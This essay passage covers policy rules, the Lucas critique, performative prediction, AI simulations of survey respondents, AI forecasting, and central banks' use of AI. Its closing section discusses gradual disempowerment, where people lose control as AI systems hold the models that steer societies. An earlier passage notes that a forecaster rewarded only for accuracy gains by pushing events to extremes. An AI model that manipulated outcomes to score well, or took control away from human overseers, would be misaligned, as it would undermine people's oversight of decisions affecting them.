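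A central bank could follow the rule faithfully and still allow high inflation. Suppose inflation is 6 per cent and output is at its potential. The rule sets the interest rate at 10 per cent. If officials mistakenly believe that output is 8 per cent below potential, correctly applying the same rule gives 6 per cent, which is a real interest rate of zero. The estimate of potential output is the operative model in this case, because revising it changes the interest rate by 4 percentage points.

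Integral control doesn't remove the effect of a persistent measurement error. If a thermometer always reads 2 degrees low, an integral controller leaves the room 2 degrees too warm. If officials persistently think that output is 4 per cent below potential when it is at potential, a first-difference rule with equal weights on inflation and output eventually leaves inflation at 6 per cent instead of 2, as does the Taylor rule, which also weights them equally.

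Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009) point out in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* that if the Taylor rule, using the data available at the time, describes American policy in the 1970s, it is a poor guide for later policy, because the same policy produced the inflation. To find out whether it does, they needed to know what officials would have put into the formula, so they went back to research from the 1970s on how low unemployment could go.

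The historical evidence is somewhat more favorable to rules. *Historical Performance of Rule Like Monetary Policy* (2023) describes earlier research that divided American history into periods when policy stayed close to a rule and periods when it didn't. The economy did better in the rule-based periods on all six measures, for all three rules the researchers tried. The 2023 paper finds that this result doesn't depend on a particular estimate of the output gap, and also examines eight other countries.

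But the earlier comparison covers only a few periods, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that it doesn't establish causation. A central bank can easily follow a rule when nothing unusual happens, and an economy also tends to do well at such times. Good results under a rule may therefore partly reflect the absence of the emergencies that make banks abandon one.

### Deciding when to drop the rule

In his 1993 paper, Taylor assumed that nobody could follow such a formula mechanically in practice, but he tried to preserve the idea of a rule. Alan Greenspan, who headed the Federal Reserve at the time, objected that relying on a rule means assuming the future will resemble the past. He wanted considerable freedom to respond to shocks outside past experience.

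In a severe recession, the rule can give an interest rate that a central bank can hardly charge. With inflation at 1 per cent and output 8 per cent below potential, the rate is −1.5 per cent. People can avoid a rate that far below zero by holding cash, which pays nothing but costs little to keep. The formula has no term for other measures the bank might take, such as buying bonds, or for a run on the banks, which can threaten the economy before inflation or output has changed.

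Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland accept that in any given model the ideal policy responds to every variable and every shock, so a simple rule always falls short of it. But they doubt that a real central bank could carry out such a policy, and ask whether the public could follow it if the bank did. They judge a simple rule by whether it comes reasonably close to the best policy in each model and works across all of them. Many central banks depart from such rules at times, and their officials usually defend this as a response to other events.

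A bank that departs from the rule for this reason is making a prediction. If the formula gives 7 per cent and the committee chooses 5, its members must believe that the economy would do worse at 7. That belief may come from a large computer model, the memory of an earlier crisis or both, but it can't come from the formula, which doesn't compare the results of different rates. A bank can therefore set interest rates by the rule for years without consulting a predictive model, until the committee has to decide whether to keep following it.

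Taylor, in *Rules Versus Discretion*, admits that it is difficult in practice to tell whether a central bank is following a rule or using discretion. A bank may follow a rule loosely, or use its judgement and happen to arrive at the figure the rule would give. Taylor also finds that central banks' independence from governments, though crucial for good policy, hasn't been enough to stop them from drifting away from rules. He suggests that they report more fully on how they use rules.

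## When a society reacts to the model used to steer it

The 1970 proof gives each state of the steered system a probability, p(s), that doesn't depend on what the regulator does. This assumption is reasonable for a room, because a better heater doesn't make frost more common, but it is wrong for an economy, where firms and workers plan around what they expect the central bank to do.

The assumption matters most where the proof removes randomness from the regulator's choices. Suppose a tax office has to pay for every inspection. If the mix of tax returns never changed, a fixed rule for choosing which returns to inspect would do at least as well as any random choice. But if the office inspected only returns that claimed more than £5,000 in expenses, people would learn to claim £4,999. Random inspections deter cheating because nobody knows which returns will be inspected, so removing the randomness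 would make this regulator worse.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas raised this problem as an objection to how governments used economic models. The large models of the time contained a version of the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Simulations with these models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

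Lucas described a simple economy that would produce such a curve even though no such bargain was available. His version tracks output instead of unemployment, but the two usually move in opposite directions. Each seller sees the price in her own market and has to guess what it means. If the price of bread rises by 4 per cent, perhaps more people want bread, and a baker should bake more. Or perhaps all prices have risen by 4 per cent, and she has nothing to gain. If she expected 2 per cent inflation, she will treat part of the other 2 points as real demand. Adding up all the sellers gives:

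y = g(π − πᵉ)

As in the Taylor rule, y is the output gap and π is inflation. πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and g measures how strongly sellers respond to a surprise. If g is 0.5, the results are:

| Expected inflation (%) | Actual inflation (%) | Output gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |

While people expect 2 per cent inflation, chance variations in inflation produce results like those in the first three rows. A statistician will find that each extra point of inflation comes with half a point of extra output. But a government that permanently raises inflation to 6 per cent gets the extra output only until people expect 6 per cent.

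The slope g can shift too. In Lucas's model, g is proportional to τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of price changes specific to one market and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, sellers attribute half of any surprise to their own market. If erratic policy triples σ², they attribute only a quarter, and g falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

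Another of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms buy sooner if they expect the credit to end next year than if they think it is permanent. Lucas calculated that turning on a credit that lasts one year, and comes back after five years on average, would raise the amount of equipment firms want about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower this figure somewhat. The government takes the same action in both cases, but the result depends on what firms think it will do next.

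Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept adjusting the equations to fit their latest errors. He denied that this was evidence the models could compare policies. A model can therefore forecast an economy well under the present policy without being able to predict the effects of a different one, which a regulator needs it to do.

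His remedy was to estimate how people's behaviour varies with the policy rule. This is feasible only if people understand the rule, so he concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". He claimed only that economists can estimate the effects of fixed rules, not that such rules give better results than discretion. The four models in which economists later tested simple interest-rate rules meet part of his objection, because the people in them form expectations consistent with the model.

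Lucas's logic is sound, but a central bank can't use it to predict whether an old estimate will stop working in three months or three years. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard looked for the effects of the Federal Reserve's policy change of October 1979. He found little evidence that the change had directly shifted the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it had shifted the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates.

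### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A regulator can also affect people just by publishing what it expects. Suppose a radio station forecasts the percentage of drivers who will take a bridge instead of a tunnel. With no forecast, 65 per cent would take the bridge. When the station announces a forecast of P per cent, some drivers switch to avoid the traffic, and the actual figure is:

R(P) = 80 − 0.6P

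If the station announces that 65 per cent will take the bridge, only 41 per cent do. If it announces 41 per cent the next day, 55 per cent take it. These forecasts are self-defeating, because announcing them moves the outcome away from them. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes its customers withdraw their money and the bank fails as a result.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election polls both proved that a public forecast can still come true. The forecast must be a *fixed point*, a forecast P* for which R(P*) = P*. In the bridge example, this is 50 per cent, because 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50.

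A fixed point must exist if the outcome is bounded and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For a percentage, R(0) is at least 0 and R(100) is at most 100. As the forecast P rises from 0 to 100, the outcome starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it, so at some point the two must be equal. The 1954 proofs used Brouwer's theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once.

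Continuity can fail when many people react to the same threshold. If every driver avoids the bridge when the forecast is 50 per cent or more and takes it otherwise, no forecast is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This can happen even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

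Finding a fixed point is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know R, including how much people will believe the forecast. If half the drivers ignored the radio, the correct forecast for the bridge would be about 56 per cent instead of 50.

Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like the drivers, from people who do the same, like the bank's customers. When everyone is of the second kind and fully believes the forecaster, more than one forecast can come true. Either "the bank will survive" or "the bank will fail" may prove correct if announced, so a forecaster who wants only to be right has no reason to prefer the first.

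### Re-estimating the forecast

Many forecasters deal with a changing population by refitting their model to the latest data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the model itself causes the change. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about.

Suppose a ministry publishes a monthly forecast of how many kilos of rice the average household will buy. Households that fear a shortage buy more when the forecast is higher, so the average household actually buys 10 kilos plus 0.5 times the forecast. Each month the ministry publishes the previous month's average as its new forecast. The table also includes a more nervous population, for which the factor is 1.2 instead of 0.5.

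| Month | Forecast (factor 0.5) | Average bought | Forecast (factor 1.2) | Average bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |

With a factor of 0.5, the distance from 20 halves every month, so the forecast settles at 20 and comes true. With a factor of 1.2, both columns grow until something outside the equation, such as empty shops, stops them. The equation still has a fixed point, at −50 kilos, but nobody can buy a negative amount of rice, and re-estimation moves the forecast away from that point.

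Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. A model has adjustable numbers θ, and using it produces a population of data D(θ). The model is *performatively stable* if no other θ would fit D(θ) better, so that refitting it changes nothing. Refitting converges to a single stable model if:

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the population moves when θ changes by one unit. γ and β describe the loss, the score that penalizes errors. γ is the loss's minimum upward curvature as θ changes, and β limits how fast the loss's slope changes when either θ or the data change. For forecasts of an average, scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the rice example ε is the factor itself, which is why 0.5 works and 1.2 doesn't.

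The condition also covers self-defeating forecasts, for which only the size of the reaction counts. In the bridge example, the reaction is 0.6, so re-estimation leads to 50 per cent. If the drivers reacted twice as strongly, with R(P) = 110 − 1.2P and limits at 0 and 100, the correct forecast would still be 50. But a station that started at 55 would announce 44, then 57, then 41, and eventually alternate between 0 and 100 per cent.

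Smaller steps can fix this. If the station moved its forecast only halfway towards the latest figure, the forecast would go from 55 to 49.5 and then to 50.05. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes such methods, which slow retraining to prevent large jumps. They wouldn't help the ministry with the nervous households, because purchases there always exceed the forecast, so any step towards the latest figure raises purchases further.

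### A stable forecast and a good outcome

A forecast of 20 kilos is stable and correct, but if the shops can supply only 12 kilos per household, publishing that forecast helps to empty the shops. To keep purchases at 12, the ministry would have to announce a false forecast of 4. Households would soon notice that they had bought three times the forecast and might stop believing the ministry, which would change the factor of 0.5.

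A prediction can be accurate and still harm people, or help them and turn out to be inaccurate. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The prediction looks accurate because it helped cause the default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the opposite case, in which a school predicts which students are unlikely to graduate and gives them extra help. If the help works, those students graduate and the predictions are wrong.

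A stable model can still be inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish it from the *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the population it produces. Under their conditions on the loss and the population's response, the two are close, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss of all.

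Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found the same problem in a modern answer to Morgenstern. He proved that a forecaster can always learn to make *calibrated* forecasts, however abruptly the people affected react. Calibrated means roughly that events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. The proof assumes that the outcome is bounded and that the forecasts don't affect the characteristics on which the forecaster bases them. The forecasts may also have to be random.

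In his counterexample, the chance of an event is 1 percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and 1 point lower if it is more, so no single forecast is correct. If the forecaster chooses at random between 50 per cent and slightly above 50, the errors cancel and the forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated. But they don't help predict when the event will happen, and their mean squared error of 0.25 is about as bad as possible here. Always forecasting 0 would make the event happen one time in a hundred, with a mean squared error of 0.01. Always forecasting 100 per cent would make it happen 99 times in a hundred, with the same error.

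A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would therefore push the event's probability to one extreme or the other, whether the event was a bank failure or a recovery. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a reader explains that such a forecaster gains both by describing the outcome correctly and by making it more predictable. The entropy score of 1970 has the same flaw, since in Perdomo's example either extreme reduces the event's entropy from 1 bit to 0.08.

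### Evidence from real populations

The theory of performative prediction is much better developed than the evidence about how strongly people react. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they used a formula to simulate how applicants would change things like their number of open credit lines to look safer. The test is a good check on the mathematics, but it can't show how large ε, the strength of the reaction, is for actual borrowers.

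There is surprisingly little evidence that people join the majority they read about in election polls, according to *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. A better-known case comes from financial markets. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by MacKenzie and Millo on a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. They found that the formula "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. Its later accuracy was therefore poor evidence that it had described the market correctly before anyone used it.

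Limited samples make these effects harder to measure. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) asks whether a German job centre could train a model on people in Bavaria and then use it for the whole country. The centre's earlier predictions had already changed the Bavarians' outcomes, and people across the country would react to the new model in turn. A good fit to the Bavarian data wouldn't answer the question, because it wouldn't show how people elsewhere would respond.

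### What a regulator of people has to model

Re-estimation can lead to a stable forecast without any model of how people react. The ministry reaches 20 kilos without knowing the factor of 0.5, much as the integral controller cancels heat it never measures. But to keep purchases at 12, the ministry has to know how households would react to a forecast it has never published.

The data become less helpful as the forecast settles. After a while, every month shows a forecast of 20 and an average of 20. The records would look the same if households ignored the ministry and always bought 20 kilos. To find out whether households respond to the forecast, the ministry needs records from the early months, when the forecast was still changing, or it has to change the forecast on purpose and see whether purchases change too.

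A defender of the 1970 theorem could restore the fixed probabilities by dividing the system differently. The regulator's action would be its whole published rule, and the state would include only things the rule can't change, such as the weather. The function ψ, which gives the outcome, would then have to include everything people do in response to the rule. The proof would work again, but only by assuming those responses, which are the hardest part to find out.

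People's responses depend on their own model of the regulator. In Lucas's example, firms' reactions to a tax credit depend on how long they think it will last. Similarly, taxpayers fill in their returns based on what they think inspectors look for. A regulator of people therefore has to model what they believe about it, how they revise those beliefs when it acts, and what they do as a result. If it changes its rule without telling anyone, its past estimates are of little use until people have worked out the new rule.

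## How well AI systems model societies, and who acts on those models

A ministry could test an unpublished forecast on simulated households to estimate how real ones would react. Large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, have made such simulations cheap to run. How well these systems model a society is a separate question from whether anyone bases decisions on them. Policymakers who rely on mistaken estimates of the output gap can steer an economy badly for years, while even an excellent model has no effect if nobody consults it.

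### A thousand interviewed Americans

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of simulated people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on attitudes, took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated these measures, which showed how consistently each person responded.

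The researchers gave a language model each participant's interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) recounts that the original simulations reproduced participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

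| Basis for guessing a person's survey answers | Answers matched (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 35 |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4 |
| The interview | 69.4 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

Dividing each figure by 79.5 makes it comparable to the original 85 per cent, and gives 87 per cent for the interview simulations and 92 per cent for the combined ones. But giving the most common answer to each question would score 75 per cent without any knowledge of the individuals, so scores on this scale are less impressive than they sound.

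An ordinary statistical method that used demographic facts and people's other survey answers matched 72.6 per cent, about the same as the combined simulations. But it had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question. A simulation can be tried on a question that nobody has answered yet, which is its main attraction for a government considering something new.

The simulations were much worse at predicting what people do with money. In one of the five games, a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. If every choice in the games ran from £0 to £10, the combined simulations would be off by £2.90 on average, compared with £2.80 for guessing the average choice for everyone. The simulated people came too close to maximizing their own earnings. Two hours of interview did not correct this bias, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting reactions to a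 tax.

The five experiments are even closer to what a policymaker needs, because each compares people who received a treatment with people who didn't. The combined simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and simulations based only on demographic facts exaggerated them by 8.2. The effects are measured relative to how much people vary, so part of the exaggeration occurs because simulated people vary too little. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who relied on an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about 1/24 of the people required.

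The simulations did rank the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants to know which of several leaflets works best, but it rests on five experiments. In one experiment, the real effect was close to zero. The demographic simulations showed a clear positive effect, the survey-based simulations showed a clear negative effect, and the combined simulations correctly showed no significant effect.

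### Right about the average, wrong about the person

Other researchers have built "digital twins", simulations that each represent one real person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a set based on 2,058 Americans who answered hundreds of questions in four rounds. The twins matched about 72 per cent of their originals' answers, which is 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a much broader test, in which the twins' answers had an average correlation of just 0.20 with the real people's. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model given no personal information.

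A simulation can predict people's answers with high accuracy even if its predictions correlate poorly with those answers. If 90 people in 100 support a policy, a simulation that answers "support" for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time, but it doesn't help identify the ten opponents.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* also points out that the data behind Park and colleagues' 85 per cent were not public, so outsiders couldn't check it. The rerun answers part of the criticism. Simulations built from both interviews and surveys agreed with the real person more often than with a generic simulation, whereas those built from demographic facts agreed more often with the generic simulation. Park and colleagues' survey also suits their method. The interviews directly contain the answers to about a tenth of its questions and give grounds for inferring another four tenths, which is more information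 than a twin has when it faces an unfamiliar experiment.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a comparison with 67,201 people in 74 countries, in which simulated individuals showed a systematic but modest resemblance to the real ones, and a European comparison in which the resemblance was negligible. It also cites research in which digital twins reproduced the average effects of experiments but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average.

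A government usually needs to know about groups rather than individuals, so failures at the individual level may not matter much to it. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) is a better test of what a government needs. The simulation got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographic facts and about 50 per cent by chance.

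The gain in overall accuracy was much smaller. The error can be measured as the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated results to match the real ones. On questions held out from training, the error was 4.5 per cent for the simulation, 5.1 for the statistical model and 5.6 for a method that assigned the national figure to every group. Those questions came from families of surveys that the simulation had been trained on. On newer questions, Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples had an error of 3.3 per cent, against 4.7 for the specialized simulation. Simulated populations are therefore already useful for filling gaps in surveys, though they add only a little accuracy if the national figure is known.

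### Predicting choices in the laboratory

Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, reads a plain-language description of a psychological experiment and predicts the participant's next choice.

One of its tests, the two-step task, distinguishes players who use a predictive model from players who don't. The player picks one of two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other option's, and the second stage may give a reward. Suppose a player picks the left option, lands in the stage that usually follows the right option, and gets a reward. A player who just repeats rewarded choices will pick left again, while a player with a predictive model of the game will pick right, because that is more likely to lead back to the same stage.

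The critique *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur scored 0.51 for predicting human choices in this task. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability Centaur assigned to what people actually did. If the logarithms are natural, 0.51 is equivalent to giving the actual choice a 60 per cent chance every time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. When Centaur plays by itself, it also reproduces the human mixture of both strategies, although it has no explicit mechanism for evaluating options with a model of the game.

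*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. This is a strong objection to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but it matters less to a regulator, which needs correct predictions, whatever produces them. Still, a known mechanism gives some reason to expect predictions to hold in new conditions. Without one, the only evidence is performance in tested conditions. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes the claim that Centaur applies to all kinds of behaviour. In any case, predicting a 60 per cent chance in a laboratory game is very different from predicting how a country will respond to a pension reform.

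### AI forecasters

AI systems have done better at forecasting public events. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems but that AI might pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, found that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark.

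On 5 September an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

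The result is limited because the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world and the cup covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. But their low cost alone makes these systems important. Human experts can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week to make it, while one company's AI produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. An institution could afford to ask thousands of questions it would never have put to a panel of people.

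### Forecasting an event and predicting the effect of a policy

Lucas's objection to the economic models of the 1970s applies here too. Good forecasts under the present policy aren't evidence that a model can compare policies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff, distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional forecasts of what will happen if some event occurs, and from causal forecasts of what difference the event itself would make.

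An invented example shows how much a conditional forecast can differ from a causal one. Suppose a recession threatens every other year. The central bank cuts its interest rate in nine out of ten of those years and in one out of ten of the others. A cut always lowers unemployment by one percentage point.

| | Unemployment without a cut (%) | Unemployment with a cut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recession threatens | 8 | 7 |
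| No recession threatens | 4 | 3 |
| Average over the years in which the bank chose this | 4.4 | 6.6 |

A perfect conditional forecaster would predict 6.6 per cent unemployment if the bank cuts interest rates and 4.4 per cent if it doesn't. An official who treated the difference as the effect of cutting would conclude that cuts raise unemployment by 2.2 points, when they actually lower it by one point. Estimating the effect of a cut requires comparing years with the same threat of recession.

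An AI system can easily make many such comparisons. Holding ten yes-or-no circumstances fixed gives 1,024 combinations to forecast, too many for a human panel. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something like this but that nobody has published a study of how well it works. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Its staff thought the systems had improved since but still fell short of the best human forecasters.

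Holding circumstances fixed doesn't help much with a policy that nobody has tried, because the records contain no cases of it. The forecaster has to extrapolate from other policies and account for how people would react to the new one. A tournament can score the answer only if somebody adopts the policy, and even then nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Institute researchers plan to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one decision and replay the game many times to find the true effect of that decision. The replays would show how much less accurate AI systems are on causal questions than on ordinary ones, at least in a world with fixed rules.

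Researchers have also simulated real policies. *Conditional Endorsement* tested how simulated adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy, and it cites a simulation of a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 artificial agents. Such simulations may reveal objections that officials hadn't considered, but they are evidence of predictive accuracy only when someone compares their results with what real people do, as Park and colleagues did in their five experiments. There is therefore little direct evidence that AI systems can predict the effects of untried policies, and most of it concerns which effects are larger rather than how large they are.

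### When a model is operative

A model is operative if its outputs determine decisions. The natural test is to change only the model's output and see whether the decision changes. The estimate of potential output in the Taylor rule passes this test.

Nobody can rerun a committee meeting with a different forecast, so to judge whether a committee relies on an AI system, an outsider has to look for meetings where the system and the human analysts disagreed. Suppose their forecasts pointed the same way at 20 of 24 meetings, and the committee always acted as the AI system's forecast implied. Only the other four meetings help show whether the committee relies on the system, because at the 20 it would probably have done the same without it.

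Even these occasions can disappear from the record if analysts see the AI system's forecast first and adjust their own towards it, because the committee then receives two forecasts that agree. For similar reasons, Mustacchi (2026) argues in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* that the line between supporting a decision and making it is less reassuring than it looks. She wants institutions to be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. Such a record would also let outsiders apply the test if it included the forecast the analysts made before seeing the AI system's.

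### What central banks do with AI

The best-documented official case is at the European Central Bank (ECB), where a machine-learning model has helped prepare monetary policy since the end of 2022 (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*). The model is a *quantile regression forest*, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts past periods by questions such as whether wages were rising quickly. To forecast inflation, the model finds the past periods that its trees group with the present one and gives a range of likely outcomes based on what followed them. It uses 60 indicators, including wages, costs and the prices firms expect to charge.

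Alongside the model, the ECB has staff projections, conventional economic models and a survey of its experts' judgement. For the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the model's range lay mostly or entirely above the official projections, and core inflation, which excludes energy and food, turned out 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. Under the Taylor rule, an extra 0.2 points of inflation would raise the interest rate by 0.3 points, so a disagreement of this size could affect a decision.

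It is unknown whether it did. Arce and colleagues don't attribute any interest rate decision to the model, and its track record is short, covering a few quarters reported by its own developers. Its output does get close to the decision, since ECB (2026) slides marked with the dates of the April 2026 Governing Council meeting cite its estimates alongside the staff projections. Arce and colleagues also write that the model helps to produce the short-term inflation forecast, so the human forecast isn't fully independent of it.

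The model would be a poor guide to an untried policy, however much the ECB relied on it, because a standard random forest forecasts by combining past outcomes.

The Czech National Bank has a machine-learning model that forecasts quarterly economic output. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports that the model's average error was 0.22 percentage points, against 0.21 for the bank economists' own forecasts. The bank has also tested commercial language models on inflation forecasts, according to Lupa.cz's *ČNB založila sekci pro AI*. But CzechCrunch's *ČNB koupila čipy od Nvidie a pouští na nich AI* reports that, day to day, the bank mainly uses AI to read licence applications, sort submissions from the public and monitor what people write about Czech banks.

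Most other documented uses are similarly modest. At the Bank of Canada, an AI system looks for anomalies in the data that financial institutions must submit. Chapman, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking*, say that much of the bank's work with new kinds of data doesn't use AI intensively, beyond some machine learning. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes systems that flag suspect figures for experts to review. These systems clean the data that go into economic models but don't replace the models.

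Some central bankers say they keep AI out of their decisions. Elvira Nabiullina, who heads the Bank of Russia, said the bank uses AI to analyse data but not to discuss or decide monetary policy, according to News.ru's *В Центробанке рассказали, как используют искусственный интеллект*. In a 2025 survey of central banks as investors, more than 60 per cent said AI tools weren't yet supporting their core operations, NDTV's *World's central banks are wary of AI, struggling to quit the dollar* reports. AI could still influence the figures that policymakers read before a meeting, even if it has no part in the meeting.

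Documented cases in which an AI model of the economy informs a central bank's decisions are therefore few, and in both the ECB and Czech cases human forecasters work alongside the model. None of these accounts describes a decision set by an AI model. Finance ministries and statistics offices may be ahead of central banks or behind them, since they do different work.

Traders depend on AI forecasts more openly. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic says that customers already use its system when making trading decisions, and that this is probably having a small effect on markets. Mantic has also worked for the British government, though the article doesn't mention any decision that resulted. AI forecasts could also reach official decisions through traders. Central banks use market prices to gauge what investors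 expect, so if those investors rely on AI forecasts, a bank that acts on the prices indirectly relies on them too.

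## What humans still control when AI holds the operative model

A person can control an outcome while knowing nothing about how to bring it about. A government could therefore stay in control even if it went much further than any central bank has gone and acted mainly on an AI system's model of society. This is true even if steering a society well takes a model of it and AI systems come to hold the only model good enough. But this sort of control depends on several conditions, and relying on AI could undermine most of them.

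### Disempowerment and broken feedback

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, come closest to the argument's conclusion. They hold that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't safely neglect them all, but it could if AI systems did their work. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. No AI system has to plot for this to happen, because firms and states that kept people in these roles would lose ground to competitors that didn't.

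Kulveit and colleagues' argument is mainly about dependence. A government with an excellent model of its own could still neglect citizens whose taxes it no longer needed. Models become relevant when they imagine politicians who formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Anyone reviewing the AI's reasoning might need more AI to do it. Kulveit and colleagues don't mention Ashby or cybernetics, so the step from "steering needs a model" to "whoever holds the model has control" is an addition to their argument.

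In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses cybernetics, especially the work of Stafford Beer, to explain why organizations get results that nobody in them seems to want. Andrew Curry's review for The Good Men Project describes how Davies applies Ashby's law of requisite variety. An organization has to match the variety of its surroundings, partly by discarding information and partly by increasing its capacity to understand what is happening. It can't avoid discarding information, so it matters a great deal who chooses what to discard. Another review, *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies* (2024), quotes Davies's warning that it is easy to build an information system that produces the same answer "whatever the truth is".

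Davies's best-known idea is the *accountability sink*. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes a definition under which such a sink must prevent feedback from the person affected by a decision from changing how the system operates. For example, an airline cancels a flight and leaves the passenger to complain to a clerk who applies the policy but can't change it.

Davies writes about organizations run by people. It is the second reviewer who predicts that managers will avoid responsibility by deferring to AI. In his newsletter, Davies says he thinks current AI probably won't be able to solve the management problems of large organizations (*The legend of John Henry's cerebellum*). He also thinks AI weakens the case for hierarchy, but he declines to predict whether organizations designed around it can work (*The most important number*). So he doesn't claim that whoever holds the model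 has control, either.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The objection is fair when applied to a forecast of how the process ends, since a society with failing institutions might stop building chip factories, but it matters less for a ministry that already relies on AI.

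DeLong (2024) praises Davies for defining the problem but complains that he offers little help in solving it. DeLong's summary of the book also includes an example that complicates the argument about control. Someone who wants to keep a squirrel cage warm can set a thermostat instead of watching the temperature minute by minute, and so can control the temperature without any model of how the cage loses heat.

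### A society with sixteen states

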